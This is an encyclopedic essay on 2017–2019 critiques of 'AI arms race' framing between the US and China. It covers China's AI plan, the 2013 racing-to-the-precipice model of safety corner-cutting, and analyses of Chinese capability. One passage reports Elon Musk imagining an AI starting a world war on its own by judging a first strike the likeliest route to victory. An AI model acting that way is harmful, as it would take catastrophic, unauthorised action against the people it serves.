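# Early Critiques of the "AI Arms Race" with China, and the Replies

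## China's 2017 plan and the first talk of an AI race

The "AI arms race" is a common name for the competition between states, above all the United States and China, to lead in artificial intelligence (AI). The phrase took hold in the American press and in Washington after July 2017, when China's government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 and 2019, AI safety and governance researchers objected to the phrase. They feared that developers and governments that believed they were in a race would neglect safety, and that talk of a race could produce the rivalry it described. National security analysts replied that the competition existed whatever people called it. The debate continued in June 2026, when Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) published a collection of essays against picturing AI as a zero-sum contest.

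Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. Writers can use this framing whether or not such a contest exists, so its use needs to be studied separately from whether countries are racing.

### The plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 8, 2017 and released it on July 20. Twelve days later, DigiChina published an English translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), by Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, all specialists on China's technology policy. The plan has three stages.

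| By | Technical aim | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; world-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
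| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; the world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

At the exchange rate of the time, 1 trillion RMB was worth about $150 billion.

The plan opens by calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and discusses building China's first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit of developing or adopting a technology first. It presents this as a necessary response to the major developed countries, which it describes as already treating AI as a strategy for national competitiveness and security. It also acknowledges that China was starting from behind. China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents, but it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it had far too few leading researchers.

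One of the plan's six main tasks is military-civilian integration. AI research would support command decisions, war-gaming and defense equipment, and civilian laboratories and the armed forces would share results with each other. The other five tasks cover research, industry, public services, infrastructure and large state science projects, with applications as specific as smart pastures and home health monitors for the elderly. The general goals for 2025 and 2030 also include defense, and a passage on "social governance" describes future AI that would track the public's mood to keep society stable.

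The plan also covers safety, ethics and international cooperation at some length. The State Council pledged to minimize risk and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". Its proposed measures include a code of conduct for people who design AI products, a system for tracing responsibility, and platforms for testing. The plan also says that China will take an active part in the global governance of AI and deepen cooperation on laws and rules, and it encourages foreign companies and institutes to open research centers in China. It is debatable how much weight these passages deserve, because they come with dates but no measurable targets. Some of the "security" in them is also the state's own, since one passage links AI's effects on national security to protecting secrets.

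Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's large technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. At home, officials presented the 2017 plan largely as science and economic policy. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) quoted Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, who described the plan as a major step in a strategy of development through innovation, though a science minister might be expected to say so.

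### The reception in the United States

The phrase "AI arms race" predates the plan. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter that said the key question was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recalled the letter in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The signers meant autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. After the plan appeared, journalists and officials broadened the phrase to cover nearly everything a country might do with AI.

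On September 1, 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin told students at a lesson opening the school year that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". A week later, *Wired* opened a story headlined "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race" with the remark. People who write about the AI race have quoted it ever since, usually without what Putin said next. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that some outlets had taken the remark as a Russian plan for conquest. But Putin went on to call a monopoly on AI "strongly undesirable" and promised that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with the world, as it does with nuclear technology.

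Three days after Putin spoke, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, responded on Twitter. After naming China and Russia, he wrote, "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo." Gajanan (2017), in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*, reported a further tweet in which Musk imagined an AI starting the war itself because it judged a first strike the most likely route to victory. Musk meant this as a warning, but the first tweet spread the idea of states fighting for AI supremacy. Within weeks, Lawfare's *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017) cited it as an example of the fear, "and often hyperbole", that advances in AI were provoking.

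The language became more confrontational over the winter. In November, CNN's *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (Cohen, 2017) reported that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, saw another "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The *Wall Street Journal* published *The New Arms Race in AI* (Barnes and Chin, 2018) on March 2, 2018. Later that month, Axios' *The stakes for who wins the AI race* (2018) described a global rivalry with "geopolitical and economic supremacy" at stake. The story had reached Congress by April, when the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) put China's plan "to capture the lead in AI by 2030" and Putin's remark about ruling the world into a single sentence that left out Putin's words on monopoly and sharing.

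Sam Altman of OpenAI also told US intelligence officials privately, as early as 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The account comes from the *New Yorker*, as cited in Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author was writing a paper with one of the earliest critics of race framing.

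American politics helped spread the phrase. Hass and Balin, of the Brookings Institution, wrote that great power competition had become the organizing principle of foreign policy under President Trump, and that comparisons with the Cold War were made almost daily. But a handful of headlines is weak evidence of how common race framing was. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, later set out to count how often it appeared.

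### Four terms

In the strict sense, an arms race is a military build-up in which rivals respond to each other and so arm faster than they otherwise would, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before the First World War. Two countries that each spend heavily on AI for their own reasons are not in an arms race by this definition. Most headlines in 2017 and 2018 used the term more loosely, for almost any high-stakes competition.

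In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened, and both end up less safe. Military AI is an example. Barnes and Chin reported that around 2014, Pentagon planners became alarmed by China's growing military investments and began looking for technologies that would restore the American advantage. This search became the Third Offset Strategy, and AI was a large part of it. Chinese planners studied the strategy, and according to an article in The Conversation, their assessment heavily influenced China's own approach to military AI. Robert Work, the American official who had led the Third Offset, was warning of a Sputnik moment by November 2017.

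AI may be unusually prone to such spirals. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, observed that a government can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier but cannot easily measure the rival's progress in AI, so it tends to assume the worst.

A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain is always the other's equal loss. A dispute between two countries over an island is zero-sum because any land one gains is lost to the other. Much of AI is different. A program built in Shanghai that finds tumors earlier takes nothing away from a patient in Ohio. Military advantage is closer to zero-sum because it means being stronger than someone else.

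Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, classed AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across the whole economy, such as electricity, rather than a single weapon or product. The same kind of image recognition that tags vacation photos also sorts drone video for the US military, in a program called Project Maven. It makes little sense to ask which country won a race for electricity, but a country can fall behind in using a technology that everyone has, or even one that it invented. Britain's navy built the first aircraft carrier in 1918 and planned to use carriers to spot targets for its battleships, while the Japanese and American navies used them as floating airfields and changed naval war. The comparison with electricity is therefore a reason to doubt that AI competition has a finish line, but it doesn't show that the stakes are low.

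### Four claims

People who argued about the "AI arms race" often ran together four claims that are logically separate:

1. There is an AI arms race.
2. Calling it an arms race leads to corner-cutting, which means skipping or shortening safety work, testing or oversight in order to develop or deploy sooner.
3. Calling it an arms race makes the rivalry real, because each side comes to believe that the other is already competing.
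4. The competition is real and must be met.

Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for another. Whether an arms race exists depends on what armed forces buy, and why. The claims about corner-cutting and self-fulfilling rivalry are about how talk of a race affects the people who hear it. To test them, someone has to find a laboratory that shortened its tests, or a ministry in Beijing that raised its budget, and then show that race talk was the reason, which is hard to do. In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth predicted that continued progress in machine learning would by itself set off an accelerated arms race between key countries. If he was right, the rivalry would have arisen regardless of press coverage, and its arrival would be poor evidence for claim 3.

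People can reject the term "arms race" and still think there is a competition that calls for a response. Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, called in 2018 for more American investment in AI, warning that "there might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it." Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyberspace, denied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that AI meant a new arms race. She saw it as speeding up an underlying competition with an authoritarian China, one that might threaten free expression and democratic government around the world.

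Claims 2, 3 and 4 are consistent. An official in Washington could think China's progress in military AI is a real threat and want to fund research in response. She could also believe that constant talk of a race pushes contractors to deliver untested systems, and that Chinese generals quote American speeches when they ask for money. Claims 3 and 4 can both be true because talk can worsen a rivalry that already exists. They seem to conflict because a rivalry created by talk sounds like one that was never real, but even a rivalry that began in a shared mistake is real once both sides have armed.

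The CSET paper *Mainframes* called American leadership in strategic areas of AI an important policy objective. It also warned that perceptions of an arms race could lead great powers to disregard safety, and that such a race might inhibit cooperation and increase the risk of misperception.

In practice, the claims conflict, mostly over money and attention. Horowitz thought that comparing AI to the space race, though imprecise, would be useful to the United States if it pushed the bureaucracy to act and got the attention of companies and the public. An official who accepts claims 2, 3 and 4 then has an awkward choice, because talk of a race may help win funding but also lead to rushed testing.

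### The two groups

The critics came mainly from AI governance and safety research, a small field that studies how institutions should manage advanced AI and how to keep it from doing serious harm. Its early centers were at Cambridge and Oxford, with allies in American think tanks. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the first paper devoted to the problem, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Both were at Cambridge, where Cave directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Ó hÉigeartaigh directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Even they granted that the rhetoric of a race reflected "real shifts in strategy" by companies and states.

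The national security analysts, at places such as CNAS and Harvard's Belfer Center, started from the balance of power. A Belfer Center essay warned that China was progressing rapidly and could overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade, and it also warned of the dangers of an unconstrained AI arms race.

Several people belong to both groups. Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, studied the Chinese military at CNAS and co-wrote a 2019 CSET paper on how great powers might cooperate on AI safety. Scharre, a military analyst, argued in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that the narrative of an arms race "introduces significant new risks", and wrote two years later that there is no AI arms race. Jason Matheny researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 urged a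 fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending. According to Transformer, *Wired* named him as one of the people behind the October 2022 US controls on selling advanced chips to China.

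## The first critique, February 2018, and the model behind its safety claim

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh dated their paper November 15, 2017, less than four months after the State Council released its plan. They presented it in New Orleans in February 2018, at a conference on AI and ethics that two leading scientific societies had created, and it shared the best paper award. According to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018), a notice from Ó hÉigeartaigh's center at Cambridge, the prize was sponsored by the Partnership on AI, an organization of the world's leading AI firms, including some involved in the competition the paper warned about.

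The five-page paper describes ways harm could come about but doesn't try to measure them. It groups the risks by whether there is only talk of a race, an actual race, or a winner.

Talk of an AI race can do harm even when nobody is racing. Deciding how to use powerful AI well takes long discussion among many groups, and people who think an enemy is about to win have little patience for that. Such talk could also start a race.

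An actual race would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance (the rules and oversight that surround a system). It would also raise the risk of conflict, because a government that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming lead has a motive to act before that happens, through sabotage or worse.

The remaining risks arise if somebody wins. The winner would hold great power over everyone else, even if its AI worked perfectly. This argument assumes that AI can give one company or country a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. That is a much stronger assumption than those behind the corner-cutting risk, which are only that developers benefit from being first and that safety work takes time.

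Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also considered what AI researchers could do. They observed that companies were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers. This may give researchers some influence, because no laboratory can race without them. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop powerful AI that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) sketched what such an alternative might be in *AGI*, a set of slides on racing and cooperating. Ideally, he suggested, a cooperative global venture would develop AGI under safe control, and people everywhere would be convinced that they would share in the benefits. He put rhetoric at the top of a list of things to work on immediately. But the slides, which came a year after the paper he co-wrote, still end with open questions, including whether there are alternatives to an "arms race" framing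 and how people should talk about an AGI race at all.

An alternative is difficult to find because it has to be believable. The same slides acknowledge that competition can drive innovation, and they describe many simultaneous AI competitions with changing leaders. An official who has just read about China's "first-mover advantage" may find talk of a global venture naive.

### The 2013 model

The worry about corner-cutting is older than China's plan. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled it mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. They thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for helpful discussions. The racers in their model are "teams" of developers, and the mathematics is the same whether a team is a company or a country.

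Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

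The easiest case to follow is one in which all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose there are two teams, with the leader ahead by 0.2 and enmity at 0.5. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful, the follower can overtake it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win by dropping its own safety to just below 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win would give the follower only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower would race.

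The leader therefore has to lower its safety until the follower does no better by overtaking than by holding back, which happens at 0.4. To win, the follower would then have to go below 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2, while holding back gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. More generally, if the lead is Δ, the follower gets *s* − Δ from overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) from holding back. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

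With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The leader wins in every row, and the follower never builds anything. All of the danger comes from the leader's need to stay ahead of a team that could overtake it. Less enmity would make both teams better off, even though the follower would still lose.

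Armstrong and colleagues also studied what happens when teams know less. In one version, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. They thought this was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The safety level is then μ/(*en*), again capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. When μ is high, skill matters more than skipping precautions.

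In this version, a team gives up more safety when it has more rivals. Carelessness hurts a team only if it wins, which seldom happens when it has many rivals, but the benefit of a slightly better chance of winning stays the same however many there are.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The table compares the chance of disaster in all three versions, using the paper's formulas with μ set to 2.

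| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both add to the danger. More surprisingly, so does a team's knowledge of its position in the race. A team that knows it is well ahead can avoid risks, but one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, takes them.

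There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all teams' capabilities than only its own. But I would not put much weight on the low-enmity results for private knowledge.

When enmity is 0, no team cares who wins, but that formula still gives two teams a one-in-three chance of disaster if μ is 1. It is hard to see why such teams would take that risk.

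The findings about knowledge are in some tension with Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice, since his slides recommend models of sharing and openness. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy about capabilities may be safer but can get in the way of trust, which lowers enmity. The table suggests that the benefit of trust can outweigh the added risk from openness. Two teams with an enmity of 1 that know only their own capabilities face a 33% chance of disaster. If they hold talks that reveal everything but halve their enmity, the chance falls to 23%.

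The model's main result, that competing teams skimp on safety, follows partly from its assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that precautions slow a team down and that skimping on them makes disaster more likely. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. To that extent, safety would help a team win. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it allows only one winner.

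Some evidence suggests that people behave in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate payoff and faster progress, but made a setback more likely if the participant won or tied. Falling behind drove participants towards unsafe choices. However, a setback affected only the participant who had taken the risk, while a disaster in the 2013 model affects everyone.

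### From race talk to corner-cutting

The model does not include speeches or headlines, so the claim that race framing leads to corner-cutting needs an added assumption. The most natural one is that race framing raises enmity.

An engineer at the leading laboratory who thinks of a foreign team as colleagues might have an enmity of 0.25. After a year of hearing that the country that comes second will live under the winner's rule, her enmity might be 0.5. If the other team's enmity rises in the same way and the lead is 0.2, the chance of disaster triples, from 20% to 60%.

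This step is an inference, not a result of the model. Armstrong and colleagues treated enmity as a fixed number. They suggested lowering it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects, but they didn't study what raises it. The engineer's two numbers are invented. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of competition between states, also links hostility to corner-cutting by a country that is close behind, but it doesn't explain where the hostility comes from either.

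Race framing could also reduce safety by making developers underestimate their lead. American developers who hear that China is catching up may come to believe they are ahead by 0.1 when the true figure is 0.2. If enmity is 0.5 and they act on that belief, their safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

The same formula can also support the argument that the United States should pull further ahead, since doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 improves safety as much as halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25. However, the rival has little reason to resist a fall in enmity, while it will probably try to close a wider gap, and if it succeeds the leader has gained nothing.

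Another problem for the inference is whose enmity counts. A senator may dread a Chinese victory but doesn't decide how long a laboratory tests its systems. The people who do may worry more about a nearby competitor. In the model, a race between two American companies can produce the same corner-cutting, so a rushed product launch in California would not by itself show that talk about China had caused it.

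### Can talk create a race?

The 2013 model cannot support the claim about self-fulfilling rivalry, because it starts with teams already racing.

For American talk of a race to become self-fulfilling, officials in Beijing have to hear it and treat it as a sign of what Washington intends, rather than dismiss it as newspaper exaggeration or a bid for funding. They then have to do something they wouldn't have done otherwise, such as speeding up a weapons program or restricting research exchanges. Finally, Americans have to notice and conclude that China was racing all along. If they see China's action as a reaction to their own behavior, they may back off instead. The process can just as well start in Beijing, with Washington as the audience.

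Governments also respond to their rivals' actions, which makes the effect of arms-race talk hard to isolate. Chinese planners were reacting to American policies such as the Third Offset, and policies can create a security dilemma even if journalists never call the rivalry an "arms race".

The claim also depends on what the two governments want. Suppose each values the possible outcomes like this:

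| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Both governments would prefer that nobody raced. Each does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below 50%, and to race if it thinks the chance is higher. If talk of a race moves each government's estimate from 40% to 60%, both start racing, and each then finds that its suspicion was correct.

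If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, each government does better by racing whatever it believes about the other, so talk about the rival's intentions doesn't change its choice. The claim that race talk is self-fulfilling therefore holds only if governments would hold back when they trusted each other to do the same. Someone who thinks the prize is too big for such restraint can reject the claim without denying that race talk is common or alarming.

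Race framing might still matter by persuading governments that the prize is that big. Putin's line about ruling the world was a claim about what the leader would gain. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds "Beliefs matter" in his slides after asking whether an AGI race would leave no room for many winners and whether anyone could achieve unassailable leadership.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges both beliefs that would justify racing. It argues that racing would greatly increase the risks for everyone, and so would be against the interests even of the likely winner. In the table's terms, racing alone would then be worth less than it seems. The paper also argues that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and that deterrence and cooperation can change what the opponent does.

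The forum post *Are you really in a race?* describes two cases in which people raced against opponents who weren't racing. American scientists joined the effort to build an atomic bomb because they believed they were in a race with Nazi Germany, which had decided against a comparable project. In the late 1950s, the United States rushed to build long-range missiles because it wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), some in the Army and Navy disagreed, but their views were pushed aside and the real state of Soviet forces stayed secret for years. Daniel Ellsberg, who took part in the missile effort, was among those who later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives.

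These cases are good evidence that intelligent people can be wrong about a race, but weaker evidence that the mistake creates a rival. Germany never mounted an effort on the American scale. The missile case is better evidence, because the American rush to build missiles sped up the arrival of weapons that leave a president minutes to respond to a warning of attack. But the United States and the Soviet Union were already hostile nuclear powers, so the false belief worsened an existing rivalry.

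### Early commitments to avoid a race

Before China published its plan, AI researchers had promised to avoid corner-cutting. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, held a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced a list of principles for AI. The one on race avoidance reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

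The principle has no means of enforcement, and some researchers recognized this problem. In a Future of Life Institute article on the principle, the philosopher Susan Schneider said the problem would be countries or corporations with a stake in secrecy. Patrick Lin, another philosopher, thought competition was good but an arms race was bad, and that researchers would have to develop a culture of cooperation first.

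OpenAI went further in the charter it published in April 2018. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start helping. It suggested the promise might apply when that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

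OpenAI's promise resembles what Armstrong and colleagues recommended, who thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to merge them. But OpenAI itself would judge which projects qualified. The promise would do nothing about a rival OpenAI distrusted, and in the model those rivals are the ones that make a race dangerous. Altman had reportedly already described China to American officials as such a rival.

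GoodAI, an AI company in Prague, asked the public for solutions. It began with a workshop in Tokyo on October 13, 2017, a month before the date on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper. Both of them took part, as did someone from Peking University. In their account of the meeting, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership warned that developers might neglect safety and that only a few people might benefit from the technology. They noted that a race could develop whatever the racers' motives, even if they all wanted to help humanity as fast as possible.

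Rosa and colleagues reported the view from the workshop that a race could be a useful stimulus and that it might be better to manage one than to avoid it. They also thought that ordinary progress in narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks, was unlikely to set off a winner-takes-all race, though a race toward AGI might become widely recognized in perhaps 15 years. Their most practical idea was that it "needs to be okay to come second", which is what low enmity means in the 2013 model.

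GoodAI then ran a competition, Solving the AI Race, from January to May 2018. Rosa's *Solving the AI Race finalists* (2018) reported 59 entries and six prizes totaling $15,000. GoodAI's *Round results* explains that the judges scored each entry from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including whether the parties to a race would be likely to accept the idea. The prizewinners included a plan for self-regulation and a proposal for a guild of AI engineers. Another prizewinner, Ehrik Aldana's *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), looked at how the benefits and harms that countries perceive in AI affect their ability to coordinate. The judges concluded that no entry was a complete solution.

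## Arguments from Chinese documents and US-China research ties, 2018 and 2019

Other critics of race framing argued from what Chinese officials had written, how China's AI industry compared with America's, and how closely the two industries were connected. Their findings also matter for safety, because in the 2013 model a leader that underestimates its lead takes more risks than it needs to.

### Ding's study of Chinese policy

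In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, Jeffrey Ding tried to establish what China was actually doing. Ding worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and colleagues had written their model. He translated Chinese policy texts himself, compiled statistics on the AI industry, and talked to people who had consulted with the Chinese companies and institutions involved. One of his main sources was a 2017 book on AI strategy by researchers at the internet company Tencent and at a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

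Ding wanted to correct four misconceptions, including the idea that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier, and important parts of the plan dated back to a 2006 national science plan.

Ding also found that Chinese ministries were competing for control of AI policy, not carrying out a single national effort directed by Beijing. An earlier plan had given four agencies the job of advancing the AI industry, but the 2017 plan put its implementation office under only one of them, the science ministry, and left out the other three. In December 2017 one of those three, the industry ministry, issued its own AI plan. Ministries that compete for money and authority have reasons to announce grand targets, so it would be a mistake to read every Chinese target as part of a considered strategy against the United States. Still,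 rivalry between agencies doesn't rule out an arms race. The American armed services competed for missile budgets in the 1950s, during the arms race with the Soviet Union.

Ding also disputed the belief that nobody in China discussed AI ethics and safety. The Tencent and CAICT researchers had examined the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations". At a seminar to launch their book, a law school dean said people should embrace AI and not worry excessively, while the head of a communications law institute wanted scholars to tackle the legal problems early.

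Ding's own figures show that the evidence for this point was thin. Only one of the more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference worked for a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed the open letter on autonomous weapons, three worked for Chinese institutions, all at the same university in Hong Kong. The book also recommended leadership on AI ethics as a way for China to seize the strategic high ground, so even an interest in safety could be a way to compete.

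### Ding's index

The remaining misconception was that China was winning the AI arms race. To test it, Ding built an AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capabilities. He chose four drivers of AI progress and found statistics on each country's share of them. He averaged the statistics within each driver, then averaged the four results with equal weights.

| Driver | Statistics used | China (% of world) | United States (% of world) |
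|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one kind of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Business | AI companies; investment in them, 2012–2016; startup funding, 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

China therefore had about half of America's score and led only in data. Qi Lu, the chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, was among those who thought data would outweigh everything else. Ding calculated that data would need over four times the weight of each other driver for China to draw level, though his figures give a little over five.

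The index measures inputs to AI development and does not directly measure results. Ding called it a first cut and warned that the relative sizes mattered more than the specific numbers. Much of the gap comes from hardware. Without that row, China would score 21 and the United States 28. The number of mobile phone users is also a crude measure of data. Hass and Balin pointed out that Google and Facebook each had more users worldwide than China had people.

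Some of the figures were also uncertain or changing fast. One report put investment in Chinese AI firms at $2.6 billion and another at $9.6 billion. China's share of global funding for AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, when the American share was 38%. Although the index is good evidence that China was behind in early 2018, it is a poor guide to how long that would last.

Ding quoted a Chinese general who believed the world was on the eve of a technological revolution, but he found limited material evidence that China was militarizing AI. Much of the Chinese academic writing on military AI was abstract and focused on American research. He concluded that economic growth was the main motive for China's AI push. But armed forces keep their most sensitive projects secret, as Ding acknowledged. A search of public documents would therefore probably find little even if China was building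 a lot of military AI.

### Kai-Fu Lee's prediction

Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-American venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, predicted in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that China would soon match or even overtake the United States in developing and deploying AI. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reviewed the book that November in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled *Beyond the AI Arms Race*. They praised Lee's account of the Chinese technology industry but thought his central prediction was badly supported.

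Lee argued that two changes favored China. The first was a shift from discovery to implementation. In his view, recent progress came almost entirely from one breakthrough, deep learning, and most of the hard research was done. The remaining work was to turn that research into products, and China had plenty of ambitious entrepreneurs and good engineers to do it. The second was a shift from expertise to data. Once a country had enough computing power and competent engineers, he expected the amount of data to determine how well its AI worked, and China had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined.

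Zwetsloot and colleagues replied that deep learning did not come from a single breakthrough. Researchers had laid its foundations decades earlier and were still improving it through small and medium-sized innovations. Laboratories that did fundamental research would therefore keep an advantage, and Lee conceded that America was stronger in such research. Lee's claim that discovery was largely over looks wrong in hindsight, because the large language models that now dominate AI came out of research still under way when he wrote.

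Lee's argument about talent was better supported. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a CNAS report by the analyst Gregory Allen, cited a Tsinghua University study that counted 977 top AI researchers in China and 5,518 in the United States. Lee thought China's shortage wouldn't matter much. Some researchers at leading Western institutions agreed, telling Allen that other laboratories around the world quickly replicated any breakthrough.

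The reviewers' main objection about data was that a data set is useful mostly for questions about the thing it describes. Millions of lunch orders in Shanghai can help a company deliver lunch there, but they won't help a navy find submarines. Lee wrote mostly about consumer products and said little about why an advantage in them should change the military balance. Chinese companies also had trouble using the data they held. Tencent insiders, for example, described bureaucratic and technical obstacles to combining data from the company's departments.

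Zwetsloot and colleagues also thought Lee overrated China's state projects. Their example was China's $150 billion semiconductor fund, which Allen and Elsa Kania had cited as a sign of China's strength in strategic industries. By the reviewers' count, the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while South Korea's Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone. Allen's CNAS report, published three months after the review, gave a higher figure of $20.5 billion and mentioned a second fund of reportedly $44.5 billion. The two together are less than half of the advertised $150 billion.

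In their review, Zwetsloot and colleagues also criticized the book's effect on readers. Lee warned against zero-sum thinking in his last chapter, comparing AI competition to the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs. They thought this warning came too late in a book with such a title. Journalists had understandably concentrated on the struggle for supremacy.

The reviewers feared that a return to a Cold War mindset would make the United States less secure by leading governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or to spread dangerous technology by accident. This is close to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about corner-cutting, applied to armies. The reviewers didn't name a weapon that anyone had rushed into service because of race talk, so the harm remained a prediction. They didn't want America to stop competing, and they supported measures against illicit technology transfer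 and more money for basic research.

Criticism of race framing that relies on China being behind would lose its force if China caught up, and people who had accepted it might then conclude that it was time to race. The reviewers' warning about accident-prone weapons doesn't have this problem, because it applies no matter who is ahead.

### Shared research and the meaning of "winning"

Several critics also argued that, whichever country was ahead, the two AI industries were too entangled for one to beat the other. Ding noted that China was a major market for American AI chips and that researchers in the two countries wrote papers together. Between 2016 and 2017, Chinese-backed investments in American startups rose from 19 deals to 31, and American-backed investments in Chinese startups rose from 5 to 20. Naspers, a foreign company, owned a third of Tencent, so much of the gain from a successful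 Tencent product went to people outside China.

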